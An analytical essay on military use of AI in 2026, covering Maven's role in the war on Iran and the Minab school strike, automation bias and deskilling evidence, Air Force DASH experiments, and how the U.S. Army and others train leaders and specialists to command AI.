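The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month.

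Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, says that in earlier conflicts staff could spend hours preparing target lists, including assessing whether each target fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped them do much of this in minutes. More of the time saved here would have been spent on judgement than in Stanley's example.

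Former officials told O'Connor that the systems mostly worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. The number of strikes alone isn't enough to confirm this. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 hours, and 21 reviewers each working 24 hours out of 48 could finish in two days. If a check takes two hours because it includes comparing old and new satellite images, finishing in the same time would take 84 reviewers. The same number of strikes could therefore follow careful review or almost none, depending on how many people reviewed the list and what they looked at.

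Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, points out in O'Connor's article that targeting systems help forces strike more targets faster but don't address whether more strikes will win the war. He thinks leaders have confused striking more targets with winning. A commander could check each of 13,000 targets perfectly and still make that mistake, and a daily count of targets struck might encourage it because the staff would see a number that always goes up.

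### What is known about the Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and critics quickly blamed AI. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The best-supported cause is an outdated record. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school building a military target because the site once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that a fence separated the school from the base by 2016, and that the school had bright paint and playgrounds. A preliminary American inquiry concluded that U.S. forces were probably responsible and that the error came from old intelligence. Officials gave the Washington Post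 (2026) a similar account in March.

Officials gave Bloomberg a fuller account anonymously. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, they said some American analysts noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

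Maven was part of the wider campaign, but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the public reporting does not establish that AI chose the school. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

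Palantir disputes that its software was at fault, and told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and others also blamed people rather than AI. They said the compound had probably been on a list that Central Command had built over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

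These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People created the bad record, and the software may have worked as its designers intended, but staff could still have relied on it for a check it did not make. Lee and See would trace that kind of misplaced trust to a misunderstanding of the system's purpose. After the strike, Palantir added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that Maven lacked such a check before, but not that the missing check caused the strike.

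Albergotti argues that more AI might have prevented the disaster, because software can compare satellite images in fine detail and even an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible, but the software would have helped only if someone had asked for the comparison. His sources say that people usually review targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and request a computer-vision check if they notice an anomaly. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab.

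The public still has no official account of any of this. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or released the Pentagon's findings. In mid-October the report was still unreleased, and the Pentagon described the investigation as ongoing. The claim that staff relied too much on AI therefore depends on anonymous officials, and nobody outside the inquiry can say how much difference any such reliance made.

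More time might not have saved the school either. A reviewer who spent an hour rereading the same database would still have seen the site listed as a military facility. A useful check needs a second source, such as a recent photograph or someone who knows the area. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams, whose job includes mapping where civilians are, and that no one from those teams had reviewed the site.

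The case also shows a problem with saving time by checking the riskiest targets thoroughly and the others quickly. A staff that sorted its list using the database would have put a Revolutionary Guard compound among the safer targets. It would do better to also check a random sample of the "safe" targets thoroughly. If 2% of 500 such targets have outdated labels, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of including at least one, so the staff would probably learn that the database has a problem.

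Officials said time was short because the administration had ordered an overwhelming assault. The school was a fixed building on an old list, and nothing about it required a decision that week. Senior leaders chose the pace that fast software made possible.

### Clausewitz's trained eye

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, used the French term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to quickly see what matters in a confused situation. It is partly a talent, but Clausewitz thought that experience, education and practice develop it.

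Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that AI threatens this ability, however good its recommendations are. Officers learn to judge through practice, which they don't get if they accept the software's answer each time. Over a career, the ability weakens or never develops. For example, a lieutenant might plan 50 attacks with an AI assistant that always drafts the plan. If a jammer cuts off the assistant during the 51st, he will have to continue without ever having worked out an attack from a map himself.

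Brittain-Hale and Soldaat describe three causes that reinforce one another, including automation bias and "algorithmic monoculture", in which officers who all use similar systems lose the variety of viewpoints that would help some of them notice a surprise or a deception. For example, if every company in a division uses the same planning assistant, they may all favour the same flank, and an enemy who has studied the assistant could predict this and prepare for it.

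They call the third cause "delegated infopolitik", meaning that political and ethical choices become part of the software, where commanders can't see them. Someone might set a planning tool to leave out any option that would get more than a certain number of soldiers killed. The captain compares the three plans on the screen, but he can't judge whether the limit is right because he doesn't know that there was a fourth plan, or that anyone had made a choice about his soldiers' lives.

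Their account of automation bias goes further than the evidence from soldiers supports. They describe it as habitual compliance in every decision cycle, and cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. The experiments with West Point cadets and Israeli personnel found little sign of such compliance. These experiments were too short to rule out habits that form over months, but they suggest that officers start out less compliant than this account implies.

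Officers who use an AI assistant also still get some practice in judgement. Generals have long chosen among plans that their staffs wrote, and nobody thinks this destroyed their judgement, but they had usually written such plans themselves as captains and majors. AI is likely to take over that work first. A lieutenant who picks from three finished plans practises comparing them, but gets little practice at noticing what is missing from all three. If Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are right, the harm would appear late, when those lieutenants command brigades.

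A commander's trained eye may also be less reliable than admirers of great commanders believe. Historians see it mostly in generals who won, and some of those generals may have been lucky, as Pfaff concedes Grant may have been at Vicksburg. Practice improves judgement only if people find out whether they were right, and most officers see few battles. Armies should want to protect good judgement, but they have seldom measured how much of it their officers have.

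As remedies, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that commanders write out their reasoning for later audit, that colleagues regularly challenge the machine's advice, and that units record signs of bias and stay able to work without the system. Writing out their reasoning would keep commanders in practice only if they did it before seeing the machine's plan, because afterwards they might just be finding reasons to accept it.

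### Skill loss in doctors and pilots

Nobody has measured whether officers lose judgement by using AI, so the closest evidence comes from other professions. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025) is one of the first studies to measure whether professionals lose skill by using AI. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors began using AI that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. The researchers examined only colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

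Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop of six percentage points runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the drop was probably not just chance, but its size is uncertain.

The AI may not have caused all of the decline in the doctors' performance. Budzyń and colleagues did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors' workload may have changed. The doctors may also have become less attentive without losing any skill, which would be easier to reverse. The study did not follow them long enough to show whether their performance recovered once they practised without the AI.

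The result probably applies best to soldiers who search video. A sergeant who has watched the flagging software put boxes around vehicles for three months does much the same job as those doctors, and may miss more vehicles when the software goes down. The result is weaker evidence about a captain who has to decide whether to attack, because doctors do the same examination many times a week and a growth is either there or not.

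Aviation offers a closer parallel to command because its evidence separates handling an aircraft from thinking about the flight. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and fly by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

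Casner and colleagues also found that pilots kept these mental skills better if they stayed engaged with the flight while the automation was flying. This gives some support to Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, because a commander's work consists largely of mental tasks. It also suggests that using automation does less harm than ceasing to think while using it. An officer who predicts the planning software's recommendation before reading it may keep much of his skill.

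The pilot study tested only 16 people, and even their hardest problems had known solutions, whereas an enemy commander tries to create problems that have none. More importantly, both the pilots and the doctors had learned their jobs before the researchers tested them, so neither study can show what happens to a lieutenant who has had an AI assistant since his first day. A school could test this by teaching half of a class to plan with AI and half without it, then giving everyone the same battles to plan with the software switched off.

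### The case that AI leaves more time to think

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example in which human control makes things worse. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep both hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The aircraft's computer sets the angle for the climb, and a pilot who tries to correct it is more likely to crash. The pilot remains responsible and monitors the launch closely.

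Officers could similarly hand some tasks to AI without losing anything important. Kahn, who also worked on the West Point experiment, thinks AI could ideally free people from technical details to spend more time on larger decisions, including whether an attack complies with the laws of war. A captain who no longer has to work out flight times and fuel can think about why the enemy left a bridge standing. Task & Purpose reported that retired General Joseph Votel supports using AI to help select targets because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people can.

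Kahn also warns that the same tools can encourage people to hand over judgements they should make themselves. The catapult launch lasts seconds and engineers understand it thoroughly, so they know the computer does it better. Nobody has comparable evidence that a computer is better at deciding where to attack.

The time software saves helps judgement only if leaders protect it. In the campaign against Iran, software shortened the work on target lists, but the order for an overwhelming assault also shortened the time available. If software saves a staff four hours and the general attacks four hours earlier, the staff have no more time for judgement than before.

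AI could also give officers more practice. A lieutenant may plan only a few attacks a year in the field. If software played the enemy and worked out the results, he could plan 40 in a month and see how each one went, feedback that real battles seldom provide. He would have to do the planning himself. He might also learn tricks that beat the simulation but would fail against people, so he would still need human opponents from time to time.

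### What the DASH experiments compared

In 2025 the U.S. Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software and people who direct air battles both produced options for the same kinds of problem.

Major General Robert Claude told a conference in September 2025 that the software had generated ten courses of action in roughly ten seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. The Air Force reported that in a later experiment, software was up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and people took around 19 minutes.

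The findings on quality are less consistent. Claude said that the machine's courses of action were not all viable, so people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. In the later results, 97% of the best software's solutions were viable and tactically valid, against 48% of the people's. The tools may have improved between experiments, but the 97% is for the best tool, so it probably overstates how well an average one would do. A viable plan also only has to be possible and tactically sound, so it can still be a poor one.

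Producing options faster does not necessarily make the whole decision faster. If software produces ten courses of action in ten seconds and an officer needs four minutes to examine each, the review takes 40 minutes. People could have written three plans of their own in less than half that time. The officer can avoid the long review by examining only the plan he likes best. If each plan has a 97% chance of being viable, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of the ten is flawed, but only a 3% chance that his preferred plan is. These figures assume that the flaws are unrelated and that flawed plans do not look especially attractive.

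Given the 48% figure, an officer who relies on his own judgement when in doubt may make the results worse. Suppose the software writes 100 plans, of which 97 are viable, and an officer rejects all three flawed plans but also ten good ones. If he replaces the 13 with his own plans, 48% of which are viable, the number of viable plans falls to about 93. If he instead asks the software for 13 new plans, the number rises to nearly 100, provided that the software does not repeat its mistakes.

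In work like this, an officer may therefore need to be better at recognising a bad plan than at writing a good one. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat would presumably answer that people learn to recognise bad plans by writing good ones. The DASH experiments cannot settle this, because they compared people with software over minutes and did not compare officers who had trained with AI with those who had trained without it.

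## Which leaders need what training, and what armed forces now provide

Armies have to decide what to teach their leaders before anyone has compared officers who trained with AI to those who trained without it. They can teach every leader to command AI, or train specialists to advise the leaders. The U.S. Army is doing some of both, and its published figures show roughly how long each takes.

### Some training for everyone, or a lot for a few

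An AI elective at the Army's staff college takes 48 hours. A course for robotics integrators, who adapt robots for special operations units, takes 18 weeks, or about 720 hours at 40 hours a week. A battalion could put 30 leaders through something like the elective or send two soldiers on the longer course for the same 1,440 student hours. The 30 leaders would each know a little, and at least one would be present wherever someone had to make a decision. The two specialists would know far more, but if they worked 12-hour shifts in the headquarters, neither would be free to help a company in trouble.

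A short course could also do harm. In the nine-country aircraft survey, people with some background in AI followed its advice slightly more than people with almost none, so 48 hours of instruction might make a leader less careful. A school could easily check for this by testing students before and after the course.

Specialists are hard to find and keep. Howard Brewington designed the Army's career path for software warrant officers (technical experts who rank between sergeants and commissioned officers). In DefenseScoop's *After ‘hemorrhaging talent,’ the Army created a path for NCOs*, he said the Army had been losing such people to industry, though he had no figures. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI was also short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s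 ambitions*).

Even a good specialist is of little use to a leader who does not know what to ask. Suppose a specialist at division knows that nobody has tested the flagging software in fog. If a battalion commander moves his attack to a foggy dawn without realising that fog matters, he won't call the specialist, who won't know that the plan has changed. Jacob Gaskill, one of the first software warrant officers, told DefenseScoop that he and his colleagues must be able to explain to a "non-technical soldier" what warrant officers like them can and cannot do, or commanders will not employ them well.

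Without full-time specialists, a soldier with another job often looks after the robots. Lieutenant General Jonathan Braga, then head of Army special operations, said in Task & Purpose's *The Army is planning for a new robotics technician MOS* that he did not think the United States could out-compete China and Russia by treating robotics as "an additional duty". The general in charge of the special warfare school added that one short course could not prepare a soldier to manage the technology and fit it into operations. Both were asking for a new career field at the time, so they had a reason to stress the problem.

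A Pentagon task force combines the two approaches by sending experts to work inside a unit for a while. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes how the task force's team built an AI agent in a tent with cyber soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, then recruited the cyber officers to spread its use. The team's leader said the agent cut one job from 100 hours to 15. This is probably the fastest way to spread a useful tool. But the leader's figure measures time saved, not errors, and an officer who promotes an agent to other units may be slow to look for its faults.

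### What leaders at each level have to decide

Which knowledge a leader needs in person depends largely on how much time there is to ask someone else.

A sergeant or platoon leader has seconds or minutes to decide whether to accept a flag from the software, when to take manual control of a drone, and whether a robot or a soldier goes through a door first. No specialist can help in that time. The leader must already know which conditions make the software fail, what each machine will do if its link drops, and how accurate he is without the software. He can learn this without knowing how to build a model, though it helps to know, for instance, that the software recognises vehicles mainly by their outline. He also decides whether to report a wrong label, which takes almost no technical knowledge, but he needs to know who can act on the report.

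A battalion commander makes most of his decisions hours or weeks ahead. He chooses which company gets the robots, how many soldiers will run them, which strikes need a second look at the video, and when to stop using a system. To do this he has to understand test results, including which vehicles the testers used, how many of those vehicles were hostile, and what the weather was. A specialist can collect these details, but the commander has to decide how much worse a wrongful strike would be than a missed launcher, because he will answer for both. He also controls the battalion's training time, so he needs to know that soldiers become less watchful when software has been right for weeks.

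A battalion commander may have to borrow a robotics technician from a higher headquarters. According to Soldier Systems' *US Army Opens Recruiting for Robotics Warrant Officer MOS*, the Army will assign these technicians to brigades, special forces groups and higher headquarters. If three battalions of a brigade attack on the same night, their commanders may all want the same technician.

Senior staff officers make decisions that affect soldiers they will never meet. They set alarm thresholds for a whole division, decide which databases feed the targeting software, and work out how many people it takes to review targets at the pace the general wants. They need to know how the systems connect and where they do not, as the reported gap between two databases in the Minab case suggests.

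These officers also decide when an AI agent may work unchecked. Army Cyber Command, for example, began building agents for a few cyber jobs in April 2026 and has since planned a team of them, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that people check the agents' work daily, retrain them when necessary, and consider whether an agent can do each task alone. For now, a person remains involved in all of the agents' work.

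Expanding an agent's freedom step by step is sensible, but the officer who makes the decision has to remember that a few weeks of checks that find no problems prove little, and that those checks no longer count once developers retrain the agent. The officer also has to know to ask a specialist how many checks are enough.

### The U.S. Army's new specialists

The Army has created at least three specialties for this work, with similar names and different jobs.

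| Specialty | Who can join | Main work | Known progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49B, AI and machine learning officer | Officers, usually with a few years' service | Build, deploy and maintain AI systems | Created 31 October 2025; first transfers due by 1 October 2026 |
| 390A, robotics technician | At first, soldiers already in special operations units | Plan robot operations and adapt or build robots for them | Applications were due by 1 August 2025 |
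| 280A, software operations technician | Includes a new route for sergeants with software training | Build software for commanders and advise them | Seven sergeants became warrant officers in June 2026 |

The 49B officers are the closest to AI experts in the usual sense. The U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025) says they will receive graduate-level training and practical experience. Officers could apply between 5 January and 6 February 2026, and *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (DefenseScoop, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that they would complete their transition the year after they transferred. It was unclear how many the Army wanted. A commander is therefore unlikely to have one on staff much before late 2027, and may wait much longer if the numbers are small.

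The robotics technicians began in special operations. *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026) reports that the special warfare school at Fort Bragg graduated its first class of robotics and technology integrators on 29 May 2026. The students learned to design, build and maintain air, ground and surface robots, and studied some machine learning and the basics of the electromagnetic spectrum. In the last two weeks they built and used robots against a live opponent who could react freely. The course's length and date roughly match earlier plans for training the 390A technicians, so it is probably the same programme or a closely related one. However, Wasickanin does not say so, and one of the graduates he quotes was a captain.

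The school separates these integrators from operators, who learn to fly, deploy and maintain robots in another course. An operator can keep a drone working through an attack, while an integrator can take it apart and rebuild it to solve a problem that the standard model cannot. Neither job involves deciding whether to attack, so a commander with excellent integrators could still send the robots to the wrong village.

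The software specialists are the smallest group. According to DefenseScoop, there were only a few dozen in the summer of 2026, and the Army wanted four times as many. It trains them at a software unit in Texas that took about two dozen of the hundreds who applied for its latest intake. Sergeants who become warrant officers by this route must serve at least nine more years. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Software Factory NCOs become warrant officers*, the Army wants to pair them with AI specialists to solve problems for commanders. Officials told DefenseScoop that such teams would work directly on commanders' staffs, whereas the Army used to send software-trained soldiers out one at a time.

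The other services are building their own career paths for experts. The U.S. Navy has an enlisted job called robotics warfare specialist. *DAF Issues New Workforce Plan to Build AI-Ready Force* (Collins, 2026) describes an Air Force plan of June 2026 that would let AI experts earn promotion without moving into management. That may help the Air Force keep them, but the people who understand AI best would not be in command, so their commanders would still need to know enough to use their advice.

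### Courses for leaders who will not specialise

The staff college elective is the most detailed example of AI teaching for ordinary officers. In *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026), one of the elective's instructors calls AI "just another weapon system". He and a colleague teach students how language models work, just as soldiers learn how a rifle works. Each of the 130 students, who included chaplains and military police, then built an AI agent to solve a problem at their next unit. Nearly two-thirds of the students had little or no experience of using AI in operations.

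The rifle comparison fits the first half of the course better than the second, because an infantry officer who learns to clean a rifle doesn't design one and take it to his next battalion. One student, Major Andrew Fletcher, took an agent to his new unit, where it helps handle civil affairs data. Somebody else will inherit it when he changes jobs. The college apparently teaches officers to build agents quickly, but Hauck does not describe any lesson on testing them or handing them over.

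The college expects to nearly triple the number of officers graduating with these skills next year, and will move some of the first lessons into the course that everyone takes. The Army's school for advanced planners has similar intentions. Yandura, in *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education*, reports that the school will use AI in an exercise on operational warfare. If instructors let bad plans fail, an exercise is a better place than a classroom for officers to discover that a well-written plan is a bad one.

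West Point's effort was broader but shorter. Its theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine: Leadership on the Emerging Battlefield". Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers who tested its cadets, told Defense One that their training was probably not typical of the armed forces. Cadets will spend years as junior officers before they command a company, and by then most of what they learned about particular models will be out of date, though what they learned about checking advice should last longer.

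Other training is much lighter:

- The Navy had put about 500 sailors through an orientation class by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026).
- The Air Force had a team of about 100 people preparing training to give everyone basic AI literacy.
- At U.S. Army Pacific, every commander's update starts with a "data minute" on uses of generative AI or AI agents, writes Siegel for the trade site Warrior Maven.

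If the data minute lasted one minute and took place on 250 days a year, it would add up to just over four hours a year. It could still be worthwhile, because staff see their general taking an interest and hear about new uses while they can still try them. It would be more useful if some of the minutes covered failures, since staff who hear only about successes will learn what AI can do but very little about when to doubt it.

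Air Force plans go further, at least on paper. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Officers need both the permissions and the training. An officer may know that an agent could safely reroute supply trucks but have no authority to let it, or may have that authority but no training in when not to use it. Comfort alone is also a poor goal, since the Patriot crews of 2003 were comfortable with their system. In August, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) described a RAND proposal for certificates that personnel would collect over time. Short certificates would suit a technology that changes every few months, if they expired when the software changed.

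The names of these courses may change. *A 'super' rebrand* (Simkins, 2026) reports that in October the Navy ordered its people to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### GenAI.mil and its user numbers

The Pentagon has given its people access to AI much faster than it has trained them. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website where military and civilian staff can use commercial language models for office work and other tasks. By June 2026 it had 1.5 million daily users, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026).

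The word "daily" is probably wrong. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026), a senior official says that 1.7 million of the department's three million people had used the site by September, about half a million of them nearly every day. The same week, Graham (2026) reported a weekly figure higher than that total in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Weekly users cannot exceed total users, so either the officials were counting different things or one of them was mistaken. The starting figure of 80,000 is also uncertain, because Constantin gives it for the launch in December, while Harper's official used it for everyone in the department who was using generative AI when the Trump administration took office 11 months earlier.

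By the official's figures, about 57% of the department had tried the site and 17% used it heavily. That is impressive for a new tool, but it is little evidence of how leaders use AI in command, because most of the work is administrative and someone who only shortens an email with it every morning counts as a heavy user. A Marine Corps major responsible for AI said in MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD* that wider use now depends mainly on training, because some Marines "just jump in" while others are very hesitant. He wanted training to make the hesitant Marines more comfortable, but those who jump in may need it more.

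Users had also built more than 100,000 agents on the site. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for eight people, and a proper test would take longer. Most of the agents have therefore probably had no independent test. That matters little if an agent formats slides, but it would matter a good deal if officers came to depend on one for fuel or ammunition estimates. The Pentagon also plans to put the most capable models on its secret and top-secret networks, which would bring them closer to such uses.

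### How other armed forces compare

The evidence from other countries is mostly opinions, interviews and experiments, so it allows only a rough comparison. *Top air force officials ponder new leadership styles as AI takes root* (Gosselin-Malo, 2023) reports what senior officers from three air forces told a conference in Dubai. An Emirati brigadier general thought top-down decision-making no longer suited battles where information moves so fast. An Australian air vice-marshal expected commanders to delegate more, because fights will be faster and communication links will fail. The head of Italy's air force stressed connections and data, and warned that anyone who keeps information to himself will lose.

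These views lead to different training. If junior leaders are to make more decisions themselves, as the Emirati and Australian officers want, many people will need a working knowledge of AI, not just a few experts at headquarters. Italy's priority of moving and processing data depends more on specialists. But none of the three described a course, and they were speaking in 2023, before AI agents had reached most headquarters. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, disagreed with the prevailing view and said commanders might sometimes use AI to slow decisions down and think more strategically. Officers would need training for that too, because it is hard to wait when a tool answers in ten seconds.

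Other forces appear to have different gaps. Ukraine's ground robots are mostly remotely operated, so it probably needs operators and repairers most urgently, with leaders learning from them in combat. Israeli personnel were cautious about targeting software in the experiments described earlier, which suggests that a course there should concentrate on telling good recommendations from bad ones rather than on general warnings. British staff who went back to paper maps after their digital system showed units in the wrong places might have benefited from practice at working out which positions were still reliable. These inferences are based on a few cases, which don't show what the three forces actually teach.

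Some analysts suggest that Chinese commanders may prefer machines to subordinates they distrust. A commander who thinks his lieutenants are incompetent or disloyal has a reason to want drones that go exactly where he sends them, and he would have less need to teach his lieutenants to use their initiative. But he would still depend on people to maintain the drones, label the training images and report what is happening on the ground. If officers protect their careers by exaggerating their units' readiness, planning software will use the exaggerated figures.

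The claim is also about motive, which is hard to establish from outside. China could buy large numbers of drones for the same reasons as other armies, such as saving lives and striking further. The temptation is probably not peculiar to China either, since Australian officers have complained of micromanagement. Better evidence would be exercises in which commanders gave machines tasks that they withheld from capable officers. Without such evidence, an opposing army would be unwise to plan on the assumption that Chinese units cannot act without their machines or their generals.

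### Access, attendance and the ability to command

Armed forces mostly report how many people have a tool or have taken a course. The table shows how much evidence the American examples provide that a leader can command AI.

| What was recorded | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 1.7 million people have used GenAI.mil | Whether they noticed its mistakes |
| Attendance | About 500 sailors took an orientation class | Whether they now work differently |
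| A finished product | 130 staff college students built agents | Whether the agents are reliable, and whether their builders would notice if they weren't |
| Performance against an opponent | Robotics integrators completed a two-week exercise | Whether commanders make better decisions with their help |

None of these programmes has published a measure of how well its graduates command people and AI together. The integrators' exercise comes closest, because the opponent could surprise them, but it tests whether they can build and use robots. Army Cyber Command checks its agents' work every day but has not described a similar check on the officers who decide how much freedom the agents get. The staff college says that all 130 students met the elective's learning objectives, so that result cannot show which of them a commander should trust with an agent.

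In Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026), former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall suggests a better approach, using intensive simulation to judge how well operators use AI, including whether their interventions were necessary. Simulation suits this because evaluators can rerun the same fight without the intervention. If an officer overruled the software 20 times, replays might show that 12 of the changes helped and eight did harm, which he could not learn from a real battle. Kendall was talking about operators, but the method would also work for commanders.

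An army could use a simulated battle to compare the two kinds of training. Suppose 24 majors each command a battalion in the same simulation, and after an hour the planning software starts using old enemy positions. Half of the majors have taken a 48-hour course, and the other half have a specialist beside them. Evaluators record which majors notice the error and restrict the software before the battalion loses a company because of it. If ten of the 12 majors with a specialist do so, but only four of the 12 who took the course, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If eight with a specialist and five who took the course do so, the difference could easily be luck.

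The staff college could run a larger version. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* reports that the college's instructors made an AI-enabled wargame in just over a week, at no cost, and tested it in a one-day exercise. If the elective grows as planned, nearly 390 officers will take it next year. If the college randomly assigned half of them to each kind of preparation, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points.
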